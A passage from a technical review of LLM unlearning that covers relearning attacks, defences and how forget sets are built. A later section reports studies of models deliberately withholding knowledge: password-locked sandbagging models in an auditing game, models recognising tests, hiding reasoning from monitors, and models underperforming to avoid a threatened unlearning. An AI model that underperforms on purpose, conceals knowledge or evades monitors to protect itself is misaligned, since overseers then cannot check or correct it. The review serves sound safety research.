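Training on largely unrelated text can also bring knowledge back. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* describes an experiment in which RMU had reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Five examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must have survived the edit.

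Studies disagree on whether training on unrelated text restores suppressed knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that ten unrelated examples restored most of what RMU had suppressed, but Dang and colleagues found that unrelated examples did not restore it. A few examples from the forget set, or closely related to it, restored it completely. Examples from WMDP's biology material also restored cybersecurity knowledge, and cybersecurity examples restored biology knowledge, which suggests that the edit had suppressed both in much the same way.

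In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that text on the same topic lost most of its advantage in relearning when they gave every set of texts the same number of weight updates and recorded the best result during training. For Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much as passages about the characters. Researchers had generally thought that text on the same topic worked best. An earlier benchmark had trained models for one pass each on closely related, loosely related and unrelated texts, but the sets differed in size, so the larger ones produced more updates.

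That comparison measured how much wording the model's answers shared with the original model's. Some of the increase could have come from the model writing normal sentences again, without recovering any facts. Their next experiment used a stricter measure. They made Llama 2 7B unlearn ten TOFU authors. Each question gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the author's full name, and they counted a fact as recovered only if the model gave that name exactly.

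One set of training text contained other questions about the target authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set restored none of the target authors' names, even though the set contained them. A few updates on the second set restored the names, though it mentioned none of the target authors.

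The reason seems to be that the edit suppressed the phrasing of the answers more than the names in them. The target answers all begin with similar words, such as "The full name of the author is". Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning raised the model's loss on this repeated phrasing more than on the names. Training on sentences of the same form restored the phrasing, and the model then gave the names again.

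They then had GPT-4o reword the forget-set questions in many ways before the edit. After 50 steps of unlearning with the reworded set, training on the same-form questions no longer brought back any names. The model also kept more of what it knew about other authors, with an average score of 0.31 instead of 0.16. Training on text that matched the new wordings might recover more names, but rewording is an easy precaution for self-elicited forget sets. CONFS, for instance, turns short facts into questions, so many of its questions probably share the same few forms.

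### Why the knowledge comes back

Kodama and colleagues studied small networks whose weights they could read directly. After they had made a network stop recognising one clause, training it on other clauses restored the lost one. To find out why, they measured how much of the weights' movement during this training lay along the line of the original edit. The share was close to 1, which supports the explanation that the training specifically reversed the edit over the alternative that any small disturbance would have restored the clause.

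*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in the activations of large models. Across many texts, a model's activations vary a lot in a few directions, called the dominant components, and little in many others, called the minor components. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and further training often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes to the minor components lasted much better.

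Their theoretical analysis approximates the share of the change that training reverses along component k as

1 − exp(−c σₖ² t)

where σₖ² is the variance along the component, t is the number of training steps and c is a constant. Suppose c σₖ² t is 3 for a dominant component after a short run. Training has then reversed 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is 0.03 and training has reversed only 3%. The formula relies on a simplified model of training, and it assumes that the new text activates the same dominant components as the forgotten text. It could explain why dissimilar texts sometimes work, since the dominant components are common to many kinds of text.

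Two further explanations concern the weights. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, NPO leaves the weights at a "sharp" minimum of the loss, where even a small change to them can undo the edit. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* that it matters which weights the edit changed. Training on a text adjusts a weight only to the extent that the text activates the part of the network feeding into it. If an edit changes weights that respond to the forgotten text but not to ordinary text, training on ordinary text will hardly change them, so the edit should last.

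Chen and colleagues turn this into a score, the forget–retain alignment gap:

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

D contains the square of each weight's change. F is large for weights that matter more for forget-set text, and R is large for those that matter more for retain-set text. The cosine measures how closely the pattern of changes matches F and R. A high score means the edit concentrated on weights specific to the forgotten material.

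They compared FRAG with the total distance the weights had moved, which earlier work had proposed as a sign of lasting removal. Across 30 edited models that still worked properly, the rank correlation with the amount of knowledge that returned was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. FRAG mainly separates edits that target particular weights from those that change nearly all of them slightly. It is much less useful for ranking edits of the second kind, which include gradient difference, NPO and RMU.

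The distance an edit moves a model's weights is misleading on its own. Adding random noise to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model moved its weights almost as far as a successful edit did, and further training did not raise the model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. But the noise had lowered that score only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so there was little for training to restore.

### Methods meant to resist relearning

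Xiao and colleagues designed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) to direct an edit towards the minor components. They combined it with RMU and MLP Breaking, two methods that work on activations. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction. They also tried MCU alongside CIR, an earlier technique that removes the dominant components from each gradient. The table shows results from the T and V design on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, with general knowledge measured by MMLU.

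| Method | General knowledge | Target accuracy after the edit | Accuracy on V after training on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% (before any edit) | not reported |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

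MCU alone hardly helped, but the last combination was a large improvement. The original model scored 57.6%, and guessing would score 25%. After retraining, the RMU model regained 91% of the original's accuracy above chance, and the model edited with the last combination regained 20%. These figures are approximate because the original model did not get the same training. Without a reference model, it is also unclear how much of the 20% is recovered knowledge and how much was learned from T.

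Chen and colleagues' method, Forget–Retain Pruning (FRP), sets to zero the weights most specific to the forgotten text. They trained the edited Llama 3.2 1B models on the forgotten TOFU answers themselves together with the retain set, which is a harsher test than the T and V design. The table shows extraction strength, which is close to 1 if the model can complete an answer exactly from very little of its beginning and close to 0 if it needs nearly all of it. An epoch is one pass through the training text.

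| Training | Reference model | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 epoch | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 epochs | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 epochs | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 epochs | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models edited by any of the methods eventually recover the knowledge, and that what matters is how fast. However, the training text contained the answers, so any model would eventually learn them. The reference model, which had never known the facts, had reached 0.365 by the tenth epoch. The gap between an edited model and the reference is better evidence. For FRP, the gap was 0.05 after one epoch and 0.39 after ten, so the edited model still relearned the facts much faster than the reference learned them.

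FRP also damaged the model. Before the retraining, the edited model scored 0.405 for general usefulness, compared with 0.568 for NPO and 0.593 for the reference model. After one epoch of retraining, FRP was only slightly more resistant to relearning than NPO. Chen and colleagues compared FRP with versions of RMU that had done similar damage, and found that models edited with FRP regained between a fifth and a half as much of the removed knowledge.

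Other defences have weaker support. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights where small changes do not undo the edit, but Singh and colleagues found cases where the knowledge still returned. Their method, JensUn, uses a bounded loss to train a model to answer forget-set questions with a fixed reply such as "No idea". It resisted retraining on unrelated topics better than the other methods they tested, and they take this as a sign that it really removed the information. But retraining on unrelated text is an easier test than training on T, because it does not train the model to answer the kind of question that the edit suppressed.

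*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports that its method resisted reworded questions and adversarial prompts well but is vulnerable to retraining on the forget set. Deeb and Roger also tested RepNoise, which is meant to make fine-tuning on harmful material difficult. After trying many training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by training the original model.

Good results before retraining are a poor guide to how long an edit will last. When Ataee and Triantafillou gave a range of edited models the same retraining, scores rose most for the methods that had looked best beforehand. On Zephyr 7B, the RMU model scored close to chance before retraining and gained 28 percentage points afterward. But a higher score does not always mean that the target knowledge returned. In one case, retraining raised the score by partly repairing a badly damaged model, without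 restoring that knowledge in particular. Control questions on other subjects would reveal this kind of general repair, because scores on them would rise too.

### When the model wrote the forget set

If a developer runs the test by splitting a self-elicited forget set into T and V, both sets contain only facts that the model listed. In the earlier example of a model that holds 100 facts about someone and lists 38, the developer might train it on 30 of the 38 and test it on the other eight. Even if the model gets all eight wrong, the result doesn't show whether it still holds the 62 facts that the edit never targeted.

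V should therefore come from a source that does not depend on the model's answers. The person making the request could write down facts before anyone prompts the model, or the developer could take them from public records or a reference work. T can still come from the list, as long as nothing in T reveals an answer in V. The developer should then report separate results for the facts in V that were also on the list, which show whether the edit removed what it targeted, and for the facts that were not, which show what the list missed.

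A filter like RWKU's, which keeps only facts that the original model can state when asked, would leave out knowledge that retraining may release. As an illustration, suppose V has 50 open-ended questions. The original model answers 20 of them at first and 35 after training on T. With the same training, the edited model answers 30 and a reference model answers 5. The corrected recovery rate is

(30 − 5)/(35 − 5) = 83%

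If the developer had discarded the 30 questions that the original model failed at first, the test would have left out at least 15 that the original model could answer after training. This is another reason to compare the edited model with the original after both have had the same training. Dividing instead by the 20 questions that the original model answered at first would give 30/20, or 150%.

A single person may not provide enough suitable facts. With 50 questions, the margin of error on each accuracy figure is up to 14 percentage points, and facts about one person are seldom independent, since an employer may reveal a city, for example. A developer with many removal requests could combine them, training on facts about some of the people and testing on facts about the others. A developer with only one request could make a copy of the model for testing, unlearn the same kinds of facts about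 the target and some minor public figures in that copy, and use the public figures' facts as T. Facts about invented people would be easier to obtain, but the model would have to learn them by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts learned this way can be easier to remove.

### How much training to give

A model can seem to resist relearning only because the training was too weak. Chen and colleagues varied the training settings for an RMU-edited model whose extraction strength was 0.035. One epoch at a learning rate of 0.000005 raised extraction strength only to 0.047, while doubling the rate raised it to 0.461. At a rate of 0.0001, training damaged the model and extraction strength reached only 0.134. At that same rate, Adagrad, a different algorithm for updating the weights, raised it to 0.597, while SGD, a simpler one, did not raise it at all.

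The choice of text had an equally large effect. In the same experiments, one epoch on either the retain set or the forget set alone barely changed the RMU model, and only training on both produced the jump to 0.461. Format also matters. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* found that models relearned from fewer examples when the retraining text had the same format as the forget set. Retraining also restored a model's ability to pick the right letter in a multiple-choice question more than it restored the model's tendency to favour the wording of the right answer, especially after NPO.

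A developer should report the number and source of the training examples, their format, the number of updates, and every learning rate and algorithm tried. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates for up to six epochs and reported the best result. Yoon and colleagues checked after every update, because recovery can peak partway through a run and then decline. Results at each stage are more useful than a single figure, because the gap between the edited model and the reference may be tiny after one epoch and large after five.

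Picking the best of many results slightly overstates recovery, because some results will be high by luck. *When Forgotten Facts Return* deals with this by choosing the most effective settings for each method on one half of the test facts and then repeating the training with new random seeds. The original and reference models should go through the same search. Otherwise, the edited model gets more chances to score well than the models it is compared with.

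## When the model withholds on purpose

The tests described so far assume that a model answers in a test much as it would in ordinary use. A model that could infer why someone was asking might instead leave certain facts out of the list that becomes the forget set, then leave them out again when the developer checks the edit. Concealing knowledge or ability during a test is called sandbagging. Researchers have induced it in experiments, but no study appears to show a model using it to keep facts out of a forget set.

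### Four reasons for silence

Suppose a developer prompts a model for everything about Jane Doe, and no answer mentions her employer. The model may never have learned who employs her. It may have learned the fact but state it so rarely that it didn't appear in these answers. Refusal training, or some other later training, may block the answer. Or the model may infer that the developer plans to delete whatever it lists, and omit the employer for that reason.

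| Reason | Does asking again help? | Does hiding the purpose of the question help? | Does further training help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is absent | No, apart from lucky guesses | No | Only if the training text gives the fact away |
| The model rarely states it | Yes, with enough samples | Only as any new wording might | Sometimes |
| Training blocks it | Seldom | Sometimes | Often |
| The model conceals it | Not while the model infers a test | Yes, if the model no longer infers one | Often in experiments, but these used models built to conceal |

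A model may fail to show what it knows for several reasons, but only concealment depends on what the model infers about the developer. The other reasons can look the same from outside, and an edit can cause one of them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that shallow unlearning can accidentally produce a model that does badly in tests but keeps the ability.

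A developer could look for concealment by asking for the same facts with two stated purposes, such as preparing a deletion request and writing a biography. If the model gave more facts for the biography, however, that request might just be a better prompt. Taylor and colleagues found that even prompts with no obvious bearing on a task could raise the scores of models that were concealing nothing.

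### How concealment defeats both the list and the check

Suppose a model holds 100 facts about someone, and 20 of them are hard to bring out. If each of the 20 has an independent 25% chance of appearing in a round of prompts, the first round will miss about 15. The developer then removes the facts that appeared. If the edit leaves the other 15 untouched, the next round should bring out about four of them, which would show that the first round was incomplete. But if the model is concealing the 20 facts, both rounds will miss all of them, and the developer will see no sign that any remain.

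Statistical estimates of what is missing would also fail, because they rely on the model's answers, and a fact the model consistently conceals would appear in none of them.

The concealment might not survive the edit, though. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to withhold security flaws they had found in computer code. One such model reported 0.7% of the flaws it was meant to withhold. After brief training on unrelated conversations, it reported 31.4%, about as many as the unmodified model did after the same training (32.0%). Training on a retain set might have a similar effect, so the edit could lead the model to reveal facts it had left off the list.

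### An auditing game with five models

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether investigators could detect concealment. One team prepared five models, and the other had to work out which were underperforming on purpose. Only Cedar and Oak were doing so, Cedar on most of the tests and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges. Both used their full ability when their input contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the missing ability was still there.

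The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and probe the activations. They then had another 80 hours when they could also train the models. To classify a model correctly, they had to give a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% if the model was sandbagging, and at most 50% if it was not.

| Model | What it was | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
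|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforming on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforming on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the investigators classified only Oak correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to release. With training, they got Cedar and Maple right but changed their minds about Oak and got it wrong. The percentages probably overstate their confidence, because the rules rewarded extreme estimates.

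Prompting caused much of the trouble. The investigators tried a wide range of prompts and treated a large improvement as a sign of concealment, but harmless models often improved as much as the underperforming ones. They also misjudged Yew, a copy of a small model they already knew to be harmless, padded with extra layers that did nothing. They expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious.

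The probes did better. Unlike earlier probes in this kind of work, which were trained to detect a particular fact, these were trained to detect deception, so the investigators did not need to know what a model was hiding. They trained the probes on activations from a model told to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's scores were clearly elevated on many tests, and later analysis showed that they fell when Cedar received its password. But harmless habits of speech also raised the scores, and the probes did not work on Oak. The investigators could not tell which results to trust, so they gave the probes little weight.

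A deception probe might work even less well on a forget set. These probes were trained on true and false statements, but a model can leave a fact off a list without including anything false.

The exercise shows that experienced people with full access to the weights can get most of their classifications wrong. It involved only one team of investigators and ten models, five of them from a practice round, so it is too small to show how often such methods would fail.

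### Why recovery is easier than detection

The investigators' most effective method was training a model on a single correct demonstration of a task, written by a stronger model. This restored the full performance of both underperforming models, and Cedar scored higher than it did with its password. The researchers confirmed the result for Oak only after the game, because the investigators had run out of time to try a hacking demonstration.

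Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on expert science questions, and the small reference model gained 10 on a reasoning test. Tic-tac-toe scores rose to nearly 100% in most cases, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. A higher score could therefore come from an ability the model had been hiding, better use of an ability it had never hidden, or something it had just learned.

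Deliberate withholding makes the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test gets out of a model and what a stronger effort could, harder to interpret. The password raised Oak's hacking score by 13 points, but one demonstration raised it by 35. Someone who saw only the second figure would greatly overestimate how much Oak had been concealing.

Recovering a model's full performance is easier than detecting that it was withholding, because recovery doesn't require explaining why training improved the performance. Similarly, if training brings out Jane Doe's employer, the developer can add it to the forget set without knowing whether the model had concealed the fact or just rarely stated it. To bring out such facts, the developer could train a copy of the model on a thorough, accurate list of facts about a well-documented person, then prompt the copy about Jane Doe. This training might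 also teach the copy to write longer lists with more made-up items, so the developer would need to check the new ones.

This may not work as well as it did in the game, for two reasons. The tests there measured skills such as programming and reasoning, not recall of facts about a person. Also, demonstrations of other tasks did not raise Oak's hacking score, although they helped with Cedar, which underperformed more broadly. A model that concealed only certain facts about one person might likewise be unaffected by demonstrations about someone else. That would also weaken a relearning test that trains on facts about some people and checks facts about others. Training models to stop refusing requests did not help with either Cedar or Oak.

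Taylor and colleagues also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that conceal knowledge to serve a goal. A password-locked model has only learned to respond to a cue, whereas a model with such a goal might perform well whenever it inferred that it was in training and keep concealing knowledge elsewhere. Finke and colleagues have produced models that resist some forms of training-based elicitation, as have Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) in *Exploration Hacking*.

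A model that withholds for its own reasons might still be easier to catch in one respect. It may have to work out what to conceal and how, and this could show in the reasoning it writes before answering. Cedar and Oak did not have to work this out, because their training had already determined when they would underperform.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can conceal facts from a test only if it distinguishes the test from ordinary use, and recent models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary of the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon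 wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise evaluations.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models at OpenAI responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, with a correct description raising them and a wrong one lowering them. All six models behaved worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect from models trying to look safe.

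*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), reports an informal experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result for Fable 5.2 seems to contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding, but it may fit, because the added line also gave the model a good idea of what the test measured. The experiment covers one task, and its author calls the result very tentative.

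Anthropic's own audits suggest that a model's awareness of being tested affects some of its choices. Investigators examined the models' internal states and judged that this awareness was linked to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no indication of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

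This suggests that when a developer builds a forget set, a question's apparent purpose may matter more than whether it looks like a test. A request for "everything you remember" about a private person might reveal that purpose even without mentioning deletion. However, none of these studies measured whether awareness changes how many facts a model recalls.

Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming a less reliable way to catch concealment. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026)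 reports that some of these changes are happening faster than AISI's researchers expected. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes an OpenAI finding that Astra, when prompted to, can underperform in ways that monitors designed to detect sandbagging miss. These findings show what models can do when instructed, but they don't show how often models do it unprompted.

### What a warning about unlearning does

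The experiment closest to testing whether a model would hide knowledge from unlearning used the threat of unlearning as the motive. *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) gave three models a file of test questions and a document describing the consequences of the results. In one version of the document, low scores would trigger unlearning, so the model had a reason to do well. In another, scores above 50% would trigger it. For a third version, another AI model repeatedly rewrote the document to lower the scores as far as possible.

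| Model | Test | Low scores trigger unlearning | High scores trigger unlearning | Rewritten document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Arithmetic | 99.8% | 99.7% | 26.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | MMLU science | 80.3% | 80.8% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Arithmetic | 97.8% | 97.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | MMLU science | 81.8% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Arithmetic | 98.2% | 93.8% | 8.3% |
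| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU science | 73.5% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

The plain warning lowered accuracy by at most 4.4 points, while the rewritten document lowered it sharply. All three models date from 2024, so a newer one might respond differently to the plain warning.

The models may have been protecting themselves, or they may have read the rewritten document as an instruction to fail. To rule out the second explanation, Chaudhary replaced the reasoning behind the wrong answers with reasoning from runs with correct answers. The models then gave the right answer in 99.3% of cases. But reasoning that leads to the right answer should restore it whatever caused the original mistake, so this result doesn't distinguish self-protection from obedience.

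The models also often failed to follow the plans in their reasoning. On 78% of the MMLU questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer, its reasoning showed an intention to underperform, but it gave the correct answer. In one case, a model wrote that it would pick the wrong option to preserve itself, then submitted the right one.

GPT-4o-mini's arithmetic score suggests a possible way to detect concealment. The questions were multiple choice, so a model that could not do arithmetic would score far more than 4% by guessing. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that clinicians use the same principle to identify patients who exaggerate memory problems, because someone who scores well below chance must know the right answers to avoid them. On 100 questions with four options each, someone guessing at random would average 25 right answers and get ten or fewer only about once in 7,000 tests.

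Checking for scores below chance can miss concealment. In the study, small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. In Chaudhary's experiment, every MMLU score stayed above the chance level of 25%, so the check would have flagged none of them. A below-chance score after an edit is also ambiguous, because unlearning can itself teach a model to avoid correct answers. The check doesn't apply to free-form lists, which have no chance score.

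### Whether to plan for it

The study by Finke and colleagues is the closest parallel to a model leaving items off a forget set. They used a weaker model in place of a human overseer and trained a stronger one to withhold the kinds of security flaw that the overseer would probably miss. The stronger model still reported 92.5% of the easy flaws but none of the hard ones, although the original model had found 71% of those. In its hidden reasoning, it still named the hard flaws about as often as the original model did. An overseer who compared the reports with what they already knew would have found almost nothing missing.

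A model could treat a person's details similarly, listing those in public records and omitting those that only it could supply. Spot checks against public sources would then make the list look reliable. But Finke and colleagues trained their model to withhold information, and they note that natural examples of this are limited.

The case against planning for concealment is that ordinary causes already explain large gaps between what a model knows and what it outputs. CONFS missed more than 60% of the planted facts in a 7-billion-parameter model, and nothing suggests that the model was concealing them. Most unlearning experiments use models of about that size or smaller. To hide a fact, a model would have to recognise the purpose of the request, choose what to omit, omit it under every wording, and keep doing so after an edit changed its weights. Taylor and colleagues thought in 2025 that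 models would probably not evade detection reliably without specific training. Looking for concealment can also produce false alarms. In the auditing game, investigators suspected every harmless model.

One reason to plan for deliberate withholding is that the necessary abilities are appearing quickly. Current models often consider whether they are being tested, and some can underperform undetected when told to. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, since successfully concealing knowledge of the forget set would look just like removing it. Developers may also have a motive to hide what a model has retained. A company that had to prove it had deleted someone's data could train a model to pass the check without removing the knowledge, much as the organisers of the game trained Cedar and Oak.

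How much effort a developer should put into looking for deliberate withholding depends on the model and the stakes. With a small model and a privacy request, varying the prompts will probably uncover more missing facts than investigating whether the model is withholding them on purpose. With a leading model and dangerous biological knowledge, mistakes are much more harmful and the model is more capable of concealment, so the developer should not rely on its answers both to list the facts to remove and to check the result. Questions from an independent source and further training on a copy of the model can expose missing facts whether the model withheld them or the prompts failed to elicit them, so planning for concealment adds little extra work.

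## Removing knowledge without asking the model for a list

A developer can decide what to remove without relying on the model's answers. They can search the training data, or specify only what the model should keep or only the questions it should stop answering. A developer who is training a new model can leave the unwanted material out, or confine it to a part of the model that they can later delete.

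### Searching the training data

Jha and colleagues built a benchmark called CleanSlate to test whether access to training data solves the problem of choosing the forget set. It contains 4,616 songs from the American Billboard charts and 50 books. The goal is to stop a model from reciting 50 chosen works while keeping its ability to recite the others and answer factual questions about all of them. A passage counts as extractable if the model, given the 100 characters before it, has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the next 100 exactly.

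Even a single song's lyrics can appear in many documents. In one collection of text used to train the OLMo 3 models, at least 147 documents contained parts of "Never Gonna Give You Up". Matching runs of five or more words covered 94% of the song, and runs of 25 or more covered 56%. Besides lyrics sites, the words appeared in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Matching text can also be older than a song. The Weeknd's "Red Terror" quotes a poem from 1910, so about 20% of the song matched documents collected before its release, and unlearning those documents would mean unlearning the poem.

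Jha and colleagues built forget sets by running a keyword search on a sample of pretraining data and keeping the closest matches for each work. They then tried three unlearning methods with these sets: RMU, a simplified version of NPO called SimNPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own original predictions with the score of the true next token lowered. For comparison, they built a forget set directly from the passages used in the test. The table shows the average fall in the number of extractable passages.

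| Forget set | Method | Models | Works to suppress | Other works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | All six | 21.4% | 23.4% |
| Keyword search | SimNPO | Three | 10.5% | 18.7% |
| Keyword search | RMU | Same three | 32.8% | 35.5% |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | Same three | 98.2% | 83.5% |
| Test passages | SimNPO | All six | 99.4% | 86.3% |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | Same three | 100% | 84.1% |

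The six models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. With SimNPO, the forget sets found by the search suppressed other works slightly more than the target works. The search does not fully explain this, because UNDIAL suppressed nearly all the target passages using the same forget sets, though it also suppressed most of the passages from other works.

A perfect search would not have fixed this. When the forget set consisted of the test passages themselves, SimNPO still suppressed 86.3% of the passages from other works, and average scores on tests of general ability fell by 5.5 percentage points. The 99.4% in that row is also easier to achieve than it looks, because the method trained on the test passages. Jha and colleagues suspect that the edits suppressed other works because songs share wording with one another and with the rest of the training data. The edits may also have trained the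 models to avoid reciting lyrics in general.

The searches covered only a sample of the OLMo 3 training collection, which stood in for the unknown training data of the four models from other developers. A developer searching their own complete data might find more. The main advantage of a search is that it can find a document even if the model would never state the document's contents. A search cannot show which documents the model learned from, or make the unlearning method more selective.

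A private person with a rare name should be easier to search for than a song. Searching for the name would still miss documents that describe the person without naming them, and searching for a common name would also return documents about other people.

### Listing what to keep

In *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026), the developer supplies examples of what the model should still do, such as answering medical questions, rather than examples of what it should forget. The method then tries to make the model forget everything else.

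The text to forget comes from the model itself. At each of 10,000 steps, the model generates four passages on no particular subject, and training makes them less probable. The forgetting loss is the average log-probability of this text, which equals

E[log p(x)] = KL(p‖u) − T log V

Here p is the model's distribution over texts, u gives every possible text the same probability, and KL measures how far p is from u. T is the length of the text in tokens and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The last term is constant, so lowering the loss pushes the model towards choosing every token at random. With a vocabulary of four tokens and a text one token long, the loss is 0 when the model is certain of the token and −1.39 when all four are equally likely. Ordinary training on the examples to keep counteracts this for the chosen subject:

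Loss = λ · Loss_forget + (1 − λ) · Loss_retain

where λ sets the balance. The method still depends on what the model writes, but uses it as a sample of the model's general output, so no passage has to mention the particular facts that someone wants removed.

Sasaki and colleagues tested this on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the smallest Llama model gave harmful replies to about half of the jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around refusal training. Ordinary unlearning on 40,000 harmful examples reduced this rate to 21–23%. Exclusive Unlearning reduced it to at most 0.3%, and lowered accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions only from 36.7% to 36.1%. The harmful-reply rate was this low partly because a rule replaced the output with a fixed refusal whenever the model's predictions were nearly random. The same rule applied to ordinary unlearning,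 so it doesn't explain the difference between the two methods.

The method severely damages the model's knowledge of anything the developer leaves off the list. When the goal was to keep medical knowledge, OLMo 2 7B's accuracy fell from 71% to 0.4% on school mathematics and from 44% to 23%, about what guessing would give, on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam. Sasaki and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for specialised models.

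Forgetting was also incomplete near the boundary between what the model was meant to forget and what it was meant to keep. The model could often still answer general questions about health and biology, because it represents them much like the medical text it was trained to keep. This would be a problem for a developer who wants a medical model without dangerous biological knowledge.

The edit did not last, either. After further training on just 400 ordinary examples, one edited model gave harmful replies to about 40% of requests. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them. They measured harmful replies, so the results do not directly show what happens to individual facts about a person.

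### Supplying questions without answers

A person requesting removal might not want to give a developer the details they want forgotten. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) introduced Partial Model Collapse, a method that needs only the sensitive questions. It is named after model collapse, the loss of variety that can occur when a model trains repeatedly on its own output.

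For each question, the method first records the model's usual answer. It then samples several new answers and gives each a reward between 0 and 1, which is higher the less wording the answer shares with the usual one. It picks one answer at random, favouring high rewards, and trains the model on it. The chance of picking answer i is

exp(rᵢ/τ) / [exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(rₙ/τ)]

where r is the reward and τ controls how strongly the choice favours high rewards. With two answers whose rewards are 0 and 1, and τ set to 0.5, the method picks the second about 88% of the time. Suppose the question is the name of Harry Potter's owl and the usual answer is "Hedwig". The samples might include "Hedwig", "John" and "No idea". Training makes one of the last two more likely, and over many rounds "Hedwig" disappears from the model's answers.

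On TOFU, this balanced forgetting and general usefulness better than the six methods Scholten and colleagues compared it with. The model also leaked less when they sampled 100 answers per question or forced it to begin with "The answer is:". But the reward and the main test both measured shared wording, so the training optimised something very close to the test score.

Methods that train directly against the correct answer can reveal it by making its probability too low. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 TOFU questions into multiple choice and picked the option to which the edited model gave the lowest probability. With NPO, which trains against the correct answer, that option was often correct when its probability was very low. Partial Model Collapse did not reveal answers in this way.

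In theory, the method works less well for facts that the model knows but seldom states. In the earlier Volvo example, the model usually gave the wrong answer, "BMW". The correct answer, "Volvo", shares no words with "BMW" and would earn the full reward, so training could make the correct answer more likely. This problem could not appear on TOFU, because the models had learned to give the correct answers.

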